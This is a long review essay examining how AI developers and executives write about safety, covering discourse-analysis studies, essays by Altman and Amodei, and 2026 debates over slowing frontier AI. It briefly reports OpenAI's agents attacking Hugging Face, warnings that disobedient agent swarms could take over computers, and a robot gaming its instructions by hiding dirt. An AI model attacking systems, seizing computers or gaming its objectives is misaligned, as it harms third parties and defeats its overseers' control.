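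OpenAI's charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". "Fiduciary" is a legal term for the duty of someone who manages another person's affairs, such as a trustee in charge of an orphan's inheritance. The word invokes the authority of the law, and "humanity" adds a moral claim. But the orphan can later sue the trustee if the money is gone, whereas humanity can't sue OpenAI. The sentence still has some use because employees and journalists can quote it back at the company.

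The charter also asserts that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. This is rationalisation, since it presents building the most powerful models as a means of making them safe. This argument matters more than the other examples because it would justify any safety-minded company in joining the race to build such models. Testing it would require comparing leading developers' influence on safety with what outside researchers and campaigners have achieved.

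Google used storytelling in a paper on AI governance that cited the Outer Space Treaty and the Asilomar conference, at which scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. De and colleagues read these as stories in which voluntary rules and international agreements reduced the danger while letting innovation continue. Google also listed PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals that governments eventually banned, as a precedent, and a campaigner could use that example to argue for earlier legislation.

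### What three developers mean by safety

De, Lima and Zou presented their study at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely for their chatbots' market share, and dropped Microsoft because most of its documents were for business customers. They used Google to search each company's website for seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. By July 2025 they had collected 75 documents from the top results, 25 per company. About half were blog-style updates on policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and 9 were help pages or research. They left out commentary by individuals, which rules out chief executives' personal essays.

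The first author drafted codes from a random sample and revised them with the second author. Both then independently coded five further documents per company, refined the codes, and repeated the exercise. The first author alone coded the full set. Some codes described content, such as "Mitigation Measures", and others a manner of speaking, such as "Cautious Innovation".

De and colleagues' central finding is that the companies describe safety as everyone's responsibility but leave accountability vague. Anthropic wrote that it "can't do this work alone" and invited others to help. Google wanted guidance from governments and civil society, and warned users against trusting an AI system too much. De and colleagues use "accountability" only for the obligation to explain and justify harms that have already happened. If a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice, the company could reply that it had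 tested the model and warned the user, and that the government had issued no rule. It isn't clear who would have to answer for the harm, even though each party had a duty beforehand.

This is a fair criticism of how the documents read, but it is weaker for Google. De and colleagues quote Google recommending "a cautious approach for governments regarding liability", with no general change until thorough research shows that existing contract, tort and other laws have failed. Google does take a position on who should answer for harm, which is that the courts should decide under current law, and this position suits Google. Companies normally settle the details of liability in contracts and lawsuits, so blog posts are an odd place to look for them.

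Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible". The metaphor is a form of moral evaluation because it makes broader rules sound clumsy. Anthropic argued that burdensome or illogical rules might discredit the regulation needed to prevent a catastrophe. De and colleagues stress that such requests limit outside control even as the companies talk of collaboration, but they also report that the companies supported enforceable transparency requirements and independent evaluations. A company might write much the same thing whether it wanted strong, well-designed regulation or very little. To tell which it wanted, we would need to know which bills it supported and what amendments it asked for.

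The companies claimed expertise in several ways. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee and named its members, who included chief executive Sam Altman, and outside advisers such as Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Anthropic publicised the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its mission. Google argued that self-regulation and co-regulation work best in the "vast majority of instances". Distinguished names are evidence of ability, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, but they are less persuasive as evidence of independence when the chief executive sits on the committee that reviews his company's safety decisions.

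All three companies also presented safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before its release, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and learns from how people use them. Anthropic called its approach "still evolving", and Google promised to keep monitoring systems after release. De and colleagues conclude that talk of unpredictability gives the companies leeway for failure.

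Nobody can foresee every use of a chatbot. Drug companies also keep watching for side effects after a medicine goes on sale, but the medicine first has to pass a test set by someone else. If safety is only ever a process, outsiders can never say when a company failed. A good way to tell a serious process from an excuse is to ask whether the company has named a result that would stop a release. Some of the documents contain thresholds, such as Anthropic's "Red Line Capabilities" and AI Safety Levels, so the documents are more mixed than the talk of endless learning suggests.

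The last finding is that the companies compared AI with nuclear power, aviation and weapons technology, and used everyday examples to explain why a system might misbehave. Google, for instance, imagined a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its makers told it to remove visible dirt as fast as possible. De and colleagues argue that the comparisons with other industries make AI seem vast and hard to control, which supports the idea that only its builders can manage it. That may be right, but people who want AI banned make the same comparisons. The robot example seems to me to serve a more useful purpose than legitimation, because it shows briefly how a machine can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing.

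De and colleagues do not report how many documents contain each device or how often the two coders agreed, so it is hard to tell how common the devices are. Most of their quotations from Google come from two of its 25 documents. The examples show that a company wrote these things, but a reader would have to go back to the full set of documents to learn whether they are typical.

### Counting "ethics" and "safety" at OpenAI

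*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. It uses the articles to study how the company communicates with a general audience, and the publications to study how it communicates with academics. The researchers used a program to count words, grouping variants such as "safe" and "safely", and read the passages about ethics themselves.

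Only 16 of the 424 articles on OpenAI's website (3.8%) contain any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those use it once. The word appears most in an article announcing the appointment of a chief compliance officer, because it was part of his job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them use the word in the text.

| Year | Ethics | Safety | Alignment | Risk |
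|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 121 | 5 | 19 |
| 2020 | 1 | 27 | 4 | 9 |
| 2021 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 2022 | 0 | 64 | 57 | 45 |
| 2023 | 1 | 384 | 37 | 203 |
| 2024 | 7 | 687 | 40 | 386 |
| 2025 (to July) | 3 | 322 | 18 | 199 |

Wilfley and colleagues didn't adjust these counts for how much OpenAI published each year, so some of the growth in "safety" may only reflect more text on its website. Comparing words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022 "alignment", the technical term for making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, was almost as common as "safety". By 2024 "safety", which general readers would understand, was about 17 times as common as "alignment", although OpenAI's use of both words grew over the decade.

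The figures for "ethics" are also inconsistent. If 11 articles use the word once and the other 5 use it two or three times, there should be at least 21 mentions, but the yearly counts add up to 16. Perhaps the program left out forms such as "ethical", or counted articles instead of mentions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, because even 21 mentions would be very few compared with nearly 1,700 of "safety".

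The meaning of a word can change too. "Policy" appears 143 times on the website in 2017, but most of those mentions concern reinforcement learning rather than government. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, a "policy" is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. Wilfley and colleagues identified this meaning from the neighbouring words. In 2019 "safety" often referred to Safety Gym, a set of training environments for researchers, but by 2023 and 2024 it appeared beside words such as "risk", "security" and "committee".

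The word "ethics" appeared in 31 of the 180 academic publications (17.2%), more than four times the rate on the website. Wilfley and colleagues infer that OpenAI uses the word when its readers expect it. They also suggest that working with academics encourages it, since two of the three publications that use the word most had outside co-authors. Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't rule out a simpler one, which is that research papers tend to be longer than blog posts and so are more likely to contain any given word. Most of the publications that mention ethics do so three times or fewer, and some of those mentions refer only to a dataset called ETHICS.

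Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary" and that their results reveal significant ethics washing, the use of ethical language as cover for business as usual. The counts support neither claim very well. The word "ethics" doesn't appear in the website counts before 2019, so there was little to omit. It did become rarer relative to "safety", but with so few mentions the trend could easily be chance. And a company that almost never mentions ethics is hardly using the word as cover. A charge of "safety washing" would make more sense, and Wilfley and colleagues do argue that companies prefer words like "safety" and "trust" to the language of justice. But showing that OpenAI uses such words as cover would require comparing them with its conduct, which they recommend for future research.

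A company can also discuss an ethical question without using the word "ethics", as an article about protecting children from abuse might. The counts do show that OpenAI prefers the vocabulary of safety to that of ethics. This probably matters, because safety sounds like something engineers can test for, whereas other people might want a say in questions of ethics.

### Pushing criticism aside or absorbing it

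Companies that write so much about risk are adopting their critics' language. *Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a sociology master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, examines how they use that language. It covers 143 texts from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including one company that the other studies left out.

The thesis distinguishes between marginalising and co-opting criticism. A company marginalises a criticism when it pushes the risk to the edge of the discussion, and co-opts one when it adopts the criticism as its own concern and the critics lose control of it. The main finding is that marginalising some risks helps companies co-opt the rest of the critical discussion, leaving out whatever would threaten their own position or the present way of developing AI.

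Suppose a campaigner complains that a chatbot invents facts about real people, and that its maker should never have released it without permission from a public body. The company publishes a long article about reducing false answers and thanks its critics, but does not address the complaint about permission. Readers may think the company has listened, although it has done so only in part.

This idea is more interesting than the usual accusation that companies ignore risk, and it fits De and colleagues' finding about vague accountability. But a company that fixed the faults it could fix, and disagreed with the demand for a public licence, would publish the same article. To show co-optation, one needs evidence that the company left out the second complaint because it was threatening, rather than because it thought the complaint was mistaken. One could test this by checking whether companies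 also leave out false or trivial criticisms that don't threaten their position. The thesis would have a strong case if they left out the threatening ones much more often.

### Do analysts find what they look for?

The linguist Henry Widdowson made the best-known objection to critical discourse analysis in the 1990s. He complained that in Fairclough's work "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory" (quoted in Stubbs 1997, *Whorf's children*). On this view, the analyst already believes that the powerful use language to protect themselves, and reads each text as another example.

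Some research on AI companies can be criticized for using definitions that assume a conclusion. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) names a belief system among AI executives and then examines 14 texts for it. The definition describes an "excessive trust" in technology's "alleged" superiority, so saying that a text fits it means criticizing the text before weighing its arguments.

De and colleagues quote Google's view that some uses of AI could transform society so much that letting companies alone set the standards "would be undemocratic". Although Google appears to be giving up power here, they interpret the statement as reinforcing its authority, because treating these cases as exceptional leaves Google in charge of routine ones. That could be true. But if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as evidence that a company is building its authority, it is hard to imagine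 a statement that would count against the theory.

The choice of documents can also predetermine what a study finds. De and colleagues used search terms that included "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation", so they were almost certain to find these among the main themes, as they did. Their finding that accountability was vague is safer, because the search didn't guarantee it. Google's ranking determined which pages came first, and Google was one of the companies under study. De and colleagues also defined safety broadly, counting inclusion and equal access as part of it, and by that standard a document about biological weapons will seem to leave a lot out.

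Fairclough published a reply to Widdowson in 1996, and the dispute went on for years. In *Widdowson's book analysed*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, one defender claimed to have shown from quotations that Widdowson was misinformed or unfair about Fairclough and others. Even if he was, that wouldn't answer the objection. The defenders' better reply is that every reader brings commitments to a text, and critical analysts at least announce theirs. De and colleagues do this by describing their readings as situated and impossible to generalise. *CDA as Dialectical Reasoning* adds that the method must explain as well as criticise, and should study the power behind a text as well as the power in it. On this view, an analyst would support her reading of Google's sentence with evidence about what Google does when lawmakers propose a rule.

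De and colleagues published their documents and codebook, and Wilfley and colleagues released their code, so sceptics can check whether they reach the same result from the same material. This helps more than announcing a bias, which doesn't remove it.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem, and it would remain even if every analyst were impartial. Suppose that 60% of AI developers' documents appealed to the authority of experts. To tell whether this was unusual, we would need the figure for water companies, hospitals and government departments. If it was also about 60%, the finding would describe how institutions write in general, not how AI developers write in particular. Wilfley and colleagues studied only OpenAI, as did Molina Avila (2025) in *CATASTROPHIC YET BENEFICIAL*, a dissertation on the company's accounts of existential threats and present harms. De and colleagues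 compared three developers only with one another.

Regulators and campaigners use the same devices. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen cite the statement on the Center for AI Safety's website that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war", which is the same sort of analogy as Anthropic's. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's wording in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group critical of the industry, tells a cautionary tale in which an earlier trick helped to undermine plans for a high-speed railway in California and then "the trick worked again" with AI. A spokesman for the consumer group Public Citizen used moral evaluation when he accused technology companies of fighting regulation and then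 crying for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking". Scholarly papers also borrow some authority when they cite Weber.

A better design would include such texts from the start. *Framing the future of search*, a study of the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, partly does this. It covers 613 texts by Google, technology journalists and marketers, so readers can compare how these groups describe the same product. A study of safety language could also remove the names from developers', regulators' and campaigners' documents before coding them. It could recruit coders who disagree about the companies and have them write down beforehand what kind of sentence would count against their expectations. Google's remark about democracy would be a good test item, since a coder who thought it came from a campaigner might well read it as a plea for public control.

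A newer corpus would also help. The documents studied by De and colleagues and by Wilfley and colleagues end in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Amodei called for a slower pace. The companies may now write differently about the limits of their control.

### Legitimating language and sincerity

Legitimating language in a document does not show that the company is insincere. For example, a surgeon who recommends an operation may be honest and correct even though she mentions her training (authorisation), assures the patient that it is the right thing to do (moral evaluation), explains what the operation is for (rationalisation) and describes someone who recovered well after it (storytelling).

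A researcher would also need evidence from outside the published text, such as internal messages, to find out whether the people who wrote Anthropic's nuclear comparison and OpenAI's statement of its duty to humanity meant what they wrote. De and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only what companies say in public. They suggest fieldwork inside the companies, and surveys and experiments on how readers interpret the documents.

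## Executives' predictions and warnings, and whether they serve the company

Chief executives make bolder claims in their personal essays than their companies make in official documents. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each described a wonderful future that AI could bring, and by 2026 Amodei was writing mostly about how AI could go wrong. Critics suspect that both kinds of essay help the companies. The predictions may attract support, and the warnings may make a product look powerful and its makers look responsible.

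### How a promise helps to fulfil itself

In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared how the United States and South Korea had promoted nuclear power, and developed the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared public vision of a desirable technological future. Such a vision includes both a forecast and a view of how people ought to live. Once institutions have made it stable, people stop noticing its assumptions and start to see the future it describes as the only possible one.

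Publishing a vision alone doesn't make a society share it, so Barkett, who applies the concept of an imaginary to AI companies, treats executives' essays only as attempts to create one. He also borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future described by the people closest to a technology. They have an advantage over other forecasters because outsiders tend to assume that the people building a technology know what is coming.

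A related field, the sociology of expectations, studies how talk about a technology's future changes what people do now. For example, an executive might announce that AI will soon design new antibiotics. Investors who believe him provide money for computers, a young biologist joins his company instead of a hospital, and a minister who wants her country to share in the success approves a data centre. The company now has a better chance of designing an antibiotic, and each new supporter makes the promise more believable to the next. It may still fail, because public support doesn't change which compounds kill bacteria.

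### What Altman's and Amodei's essays have in common

Barkett compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Both essays appeared in autumn 2024 and deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but Barkett argues that they share four rhetorical operations.

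One operation is to deny being a prophet while acting like one. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he then predicts that AI could cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan. Barkett cites as a parallel Altman's remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". Altman is admitting risk there, not denying that he is a prophet, so only Amodei's essay is a clear example.

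Executives can also present AGI as inevitable. Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", which suggests that the destination is already set. He also reduces decades of research to "deep learning worked", without mentioning who chose to pay for it. Amodei's writing is weaker evidence, because his phrase "this is where humanity was already headed" refers to democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and he says the trend holds at least as a statistical tendency, "if not inevitably".

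Barkett also finds that both writers concede risks without narrowing their claims. Altman admits that jobs will change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and notes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data, but still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Barkett grants that the limits reflect real analysis, but thinks they mainly make the forecast look calculated. That seems a little harsh, since Amodei guesses at a tenfold speed-up and treats a hundredfold one only as a possibility.

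Finally, each essay implies that the author's company is indispensable. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei ends with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", where "we" could be humanity, AI researchers or Anthropic. Barkett counts only two mentions of Anthropic and argues that describing a future nobody can reach without such companies works better than boasting. Amodei explains that he wanted to avoid sounding like a propagandist. The scarcity of mentions fits both accounts, and critics would have called the essay an advertisement if he had praised Anthropic throughout.

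Barkett considers the objection that Amodei's opening disclaimers are ordinary hedging, the kind any careful writer does before a strong claim. He replies that a real hedge narrows the later claims, opens up alternatives or at least still applies in the rest of the essay, and that the disclaimers do none of these things. This is a good test, and the disclaimers probably fail it, though the five limits do better.

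A sceptic might also say that the essays only reassure investors and regulators. Barkett accepts this but considers it incomplete, because an executive who writes such an essay also helps create the role of humanity's steward, which he then occupies. He thinks companies in this position feel pressure to write this way, since two competitors with reasons to sound different sounded alike. He admits that he can't rule out imitation from two essays published within weeks of each other, and he has no evidence that readers accepted either man as a steward.

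### Scoring 14 texts by executives and investors

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of Cambridge University, covers more authors and partly contradicts Barkett. It starts from a list of 19 people with great influence over AI and takes two texts each, published between 2017 and 2025, from the seven who had written most on the subject. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that express strong faith in technology, sentences that contradict it, and responses to concerns about AI. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the most central ideas and the most forceful responses. This produced a total for technology (PRO) and a total against (ANTI), from which he calculated two scores:

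- Adherence = PRO − ANTI
- Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

A text with a PRO total of 10 and an ANTI total of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

The average text leaned moderately towards faith in technology, but the authors varied widely. Both texts by the investor Marc Andreessen were extreme and one-sided in their support for technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaned heavily the other way. *The Intelligence Age* scored as strongly in favour. Pérez-Urbina put *Machines of Loving Grace* in a separate category, "benign techno-optimism", because it tempers its utopian hopes with non-technical remedies and challenges the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. Barkett, however, read the same essay as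 presenting progress as inevitable. Each man worked alone, and a second reader might have shown whose interpretation was more accurate.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then answered it in a way that favoured technology. In the exception, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern insidious because repetition makes a technical fix seem the natural response to any harm. But his scoring treats every technical solution as evidence of excessive faith in technology, so a car maker who admitted that crashes kill people and then fitted seat belts would get a higher score. Refuting a criticism also counts as favouring technology, whether or not the refutation is correct.

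Five of the seven authors adhered more closely in their later text. Google's Sundar Pichai, for example, argued for regulation in 2020 and celebrated a "golden age of innovation" in 2025. Pérez-Urbina suggests that technical breakthroughs, investment and competition with China all encouraged the shift. He also warns that one person's texts may differ because they were written for different occasions, and a newspaper article about regulation calls for different language from a post about a summit on opportunity.

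Elon Musk was the only one of the 19 people on the list who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. By September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined him in supporting a slower pace.

Some of the habits Barkett describes also appear in Amodei's warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei distanced himself from people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, as he had earlier from prophets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this dismissed anyone more worried than Amodei and made him look like the sensible man between two extremes. Amodei also wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", wording that omits the companies, including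 his, that are providing it. But he narrowed his claims by adding that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

### Do warnings serve the company that gives them?

Sceptics rarely set out in full the argument that warnings of catastrophe are self-serving. It has roughly these steps:

1. When a company warns that its AI could cause a catastrophe, it also implies that its AI is extraordinarily powerful.
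2. Investors and customers want powerful AI, so the warning brings in money.
3. The warning also encourages governments to make rules, which a large company can help to write and can afford to follow, unlike its smaller rivals.
4. Therefore the warning serves the company.
5. Therefore people shouldn't believe it.

Executives' warnings often do make their products sound powerful. Quartz called Amodei's January essay a "positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment, and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That phrase might frighten a general but appeal to a drug company that could use the technology. Other warnings are much less flattering. For example, a company gains little from telling customers that its AI agents may attack someone else's computers while working.

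There is little direct evidence that talk of existential risk attracts investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion while such talk was also growing, but finds no evidence that the talk caused the investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted investors and alarmed other people at the same time. Uuk isn't a neutral party, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, but his affiliation doesn't refute the ChatGPT explanation.

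Anthropic's stock listing might have provided better evidence. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when the company's decision to delay its next model made headlines. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the news.

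Barkett recommends putting AI companies in settings where they have to appear openly as businesses with interests. A prospectus is such a setting, because a company that misleads investors in it risks legal penalties. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists safety measures among the risks to investors and warns that they could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. This warning is hard to reconcile with the view that the safety measures are advertising, but it doesn't show that these effects are large, because lawyers put almost everything that might go wrong into that part of a prospectus.

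The benefit to recruitment is easier to see. Amodei wrote in November that many of Anthropic's staff had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about this, and says that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention the practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Even so, a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic hire, as the sociology of expectations would predict. Amodei welcomes this because it gives rivals a selfish reason to copy good practices.

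The claim about rules draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it faces and benefits from it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his theory to Amodei's September essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who makes a similar charge about Amodei's later proposals. He thinks regulating the leading developers would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut everyone else out.

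Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies, which answers part of the charge. A start-up that builds a tutoring service on somebody else's model would be exempt, but one that trained a rival to Claude would face the rules just as it became a threat to Anthropic. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Drawing attention to a danger is a risky way to get favourable rules, because a company can't control what legislators do once the public is frightened.

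The last step doesn't follow, even if everything before it is true. A plumber who says your boiler is dangerous may earn money from replacing it, but the boiler may still leak gas. It makes sense to get a second opinion from someone who isn't selling boilers. Many people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly so that he could speak freely, and academics and politicians signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed their own statement, though they are less independent.

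Swoboda and colleagues also mention a 2024 complaint that complicates the argument. Whistleblowers told American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. If the whistleblowers were right, the company didn't welcome all talk of danger, and it may have wanted to choose which dangers people heard about. That accusation is more plausible than the claim that it invented the dangers.

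Some critics don't question executives' sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation. Proving Amodei's sincerity wouldn't rebut this argument. Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Experiments can test this, since it is a claim about how audiences react.

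### What "We Must Pace the Frontier" asked of companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of disobedient AI agents could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

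In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared governments facing AI to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to say hello. There he took the speed of AI as a given that governments have to keep up with, but in September he treated it as something companies could choose. The September essay therefore passes Barkett's test for a real concession better than *Machines of Loving Grace* does, because the risk changes what Amodei recommends.

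His words are better evidence of sincerity when they commit him to something an insincere person would be reluctant to do, and when outsiders can tell if he breaks his promise. The three steps in his plan differ a lot by this standard.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, letting in independent evaluators. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that these "embedded evaluators" would get desks, badges, laptops and nearly the same access as the company's internal risk teams. Hosting them costs a large company little money, but a damaging report could hurt it badly.

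Karpf doubts that such a report would ever appear. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments force them to. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid equally well by the industry's funders would hardly be independent. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

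These are serious objections, though Karpf may be too pessimistic about what evaluators will publish. METR, which Amodei named as an example, had already published a very unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. But the blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. A contract that protected the evaluators' right to publish whatever they found would answer much of this criticism.

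The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. The third is for governments to seek agreement with China. Both depend on other companies or governments, so Anthropic can support them without giving anything up until the others act. Compliance would also be hard to check. Amodei took the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but The New Indian Express notes that a satellite can count missiles. A data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

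The part about China is the easiest to explain by self-interest. Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and stop Chinese firms from copying American models, which would protect Anthropic from competitors. He might also sincerely believe that a slowdown is unsafe if China can catch up. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of such races in which the solution is to convince the laggard that a catastrophe would do great harm, not to restrict its supply of chips. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on accidents with Beijing.

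### How Altman, Musk and Nadella responded

Altman agreed the same day and promised similar evaluators at OpenAI. He wasn't simply following Amodei, because Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had quoted him in July as saying that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". By then OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. On 13 September he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they started, which left OpenAI unable to use either as an excuse for delay.

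Altman also told *Fortune* that a stock listing in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. Karpf, who trusts Amodei's sincerity but not Altman's, complained that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Altman did better by that standard, though he probably sacrificed little, since OpenAI's finance chief had told employees in August that a listing could come as early as 2027.

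Outlook India observes that Musk endorsed Amodei's argument in three words without committing himself to any policy. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, says that Musk gave up nothing by doing so and may have had a reason to be polite, because Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. This record suggests that his support for a slowdown is weak evidence of what his company will do.

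President Trump rejected the idea within days. Grech wrote on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since. Alberto reports one indirect reply, in which Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave a more qualified answer. The Indian Express reports that he backed independent auditors and wanted the plan to be "more than just talk", but he also insisted that advanced AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Self-interest can be made to fit any answer, so it doesn't help much in explaining why a particular executive gave his. A critic might say that Nadella was protecting Microsoft from a slowdown that would keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but leaders also have more to lose if they slow down and their rivals don't. Musk's company was behind the leaders too, yet he supported a slowdown without any such reservation.

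### What Anthropic had done by the end of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had adopted a rule that a newly trained frontier model may do safety work but may not help with research on more capable models for 14 days.

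Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches is unimpressed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. It does accept that the schedule changed, since Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month. But Anthropic kept selling new products while it slowed future ones. Tech Trenches notes that it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

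| Commitment | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators | Little money, but a risk of embarrassing reports | Whether evaluators arrive and publish freely |
| OpenAI won't list its shares in 2026 | Probably small | Whether it lists them |
| Musk agrees with Amodei | None | Nothing |
| Anthropic starts pretraining at least six weeks late | Part of a lead of a few months | The delay in the prospectus, but not the original schedule |
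| Anthropic holds back new frontier models | Lost sales for as long as the hold lasts | Whether the models go on sale |
| Anthropic keeps new models out of capabilities research for 14 days | Unclear, since safety work is exempt | Nothing without inside access |

Freedom Bunker reports that Google, whose AI chief had supported a slower pace, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that one company can't slow the industry by itself, and it makes Anthropic's delay more harmful to its own business.

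Amodei also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and to let an agency extend the wait. Karpf had objected in September that Amodei wanted governments to require only what Anthropic already did. This proposal would require more, since the wait would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. A cynic could say that Amodei knows Congress is unlikely to pass it. Anthropic could weaken that suspicion by waiting 60 days voluntarily, but it would then be delayed while Google and OpenAI carried on.

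## Studies of who gets heard on AI safety

An AI executive who publishes an essay can count on readers, but few journalists or officials will ask a translator who has lost most of her work to a chatbot about that harm, even though she may know more about it than he does. Researchers have studied this inequality by looking at how AI safety grew into a research field, whom journalists quote, and how people who work with AI argue about it. Employment contracts are further evidence, because they show what a company's own staff could lose by speaking.

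### How AI safety became a research field

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the people who work on existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of people in the far future.

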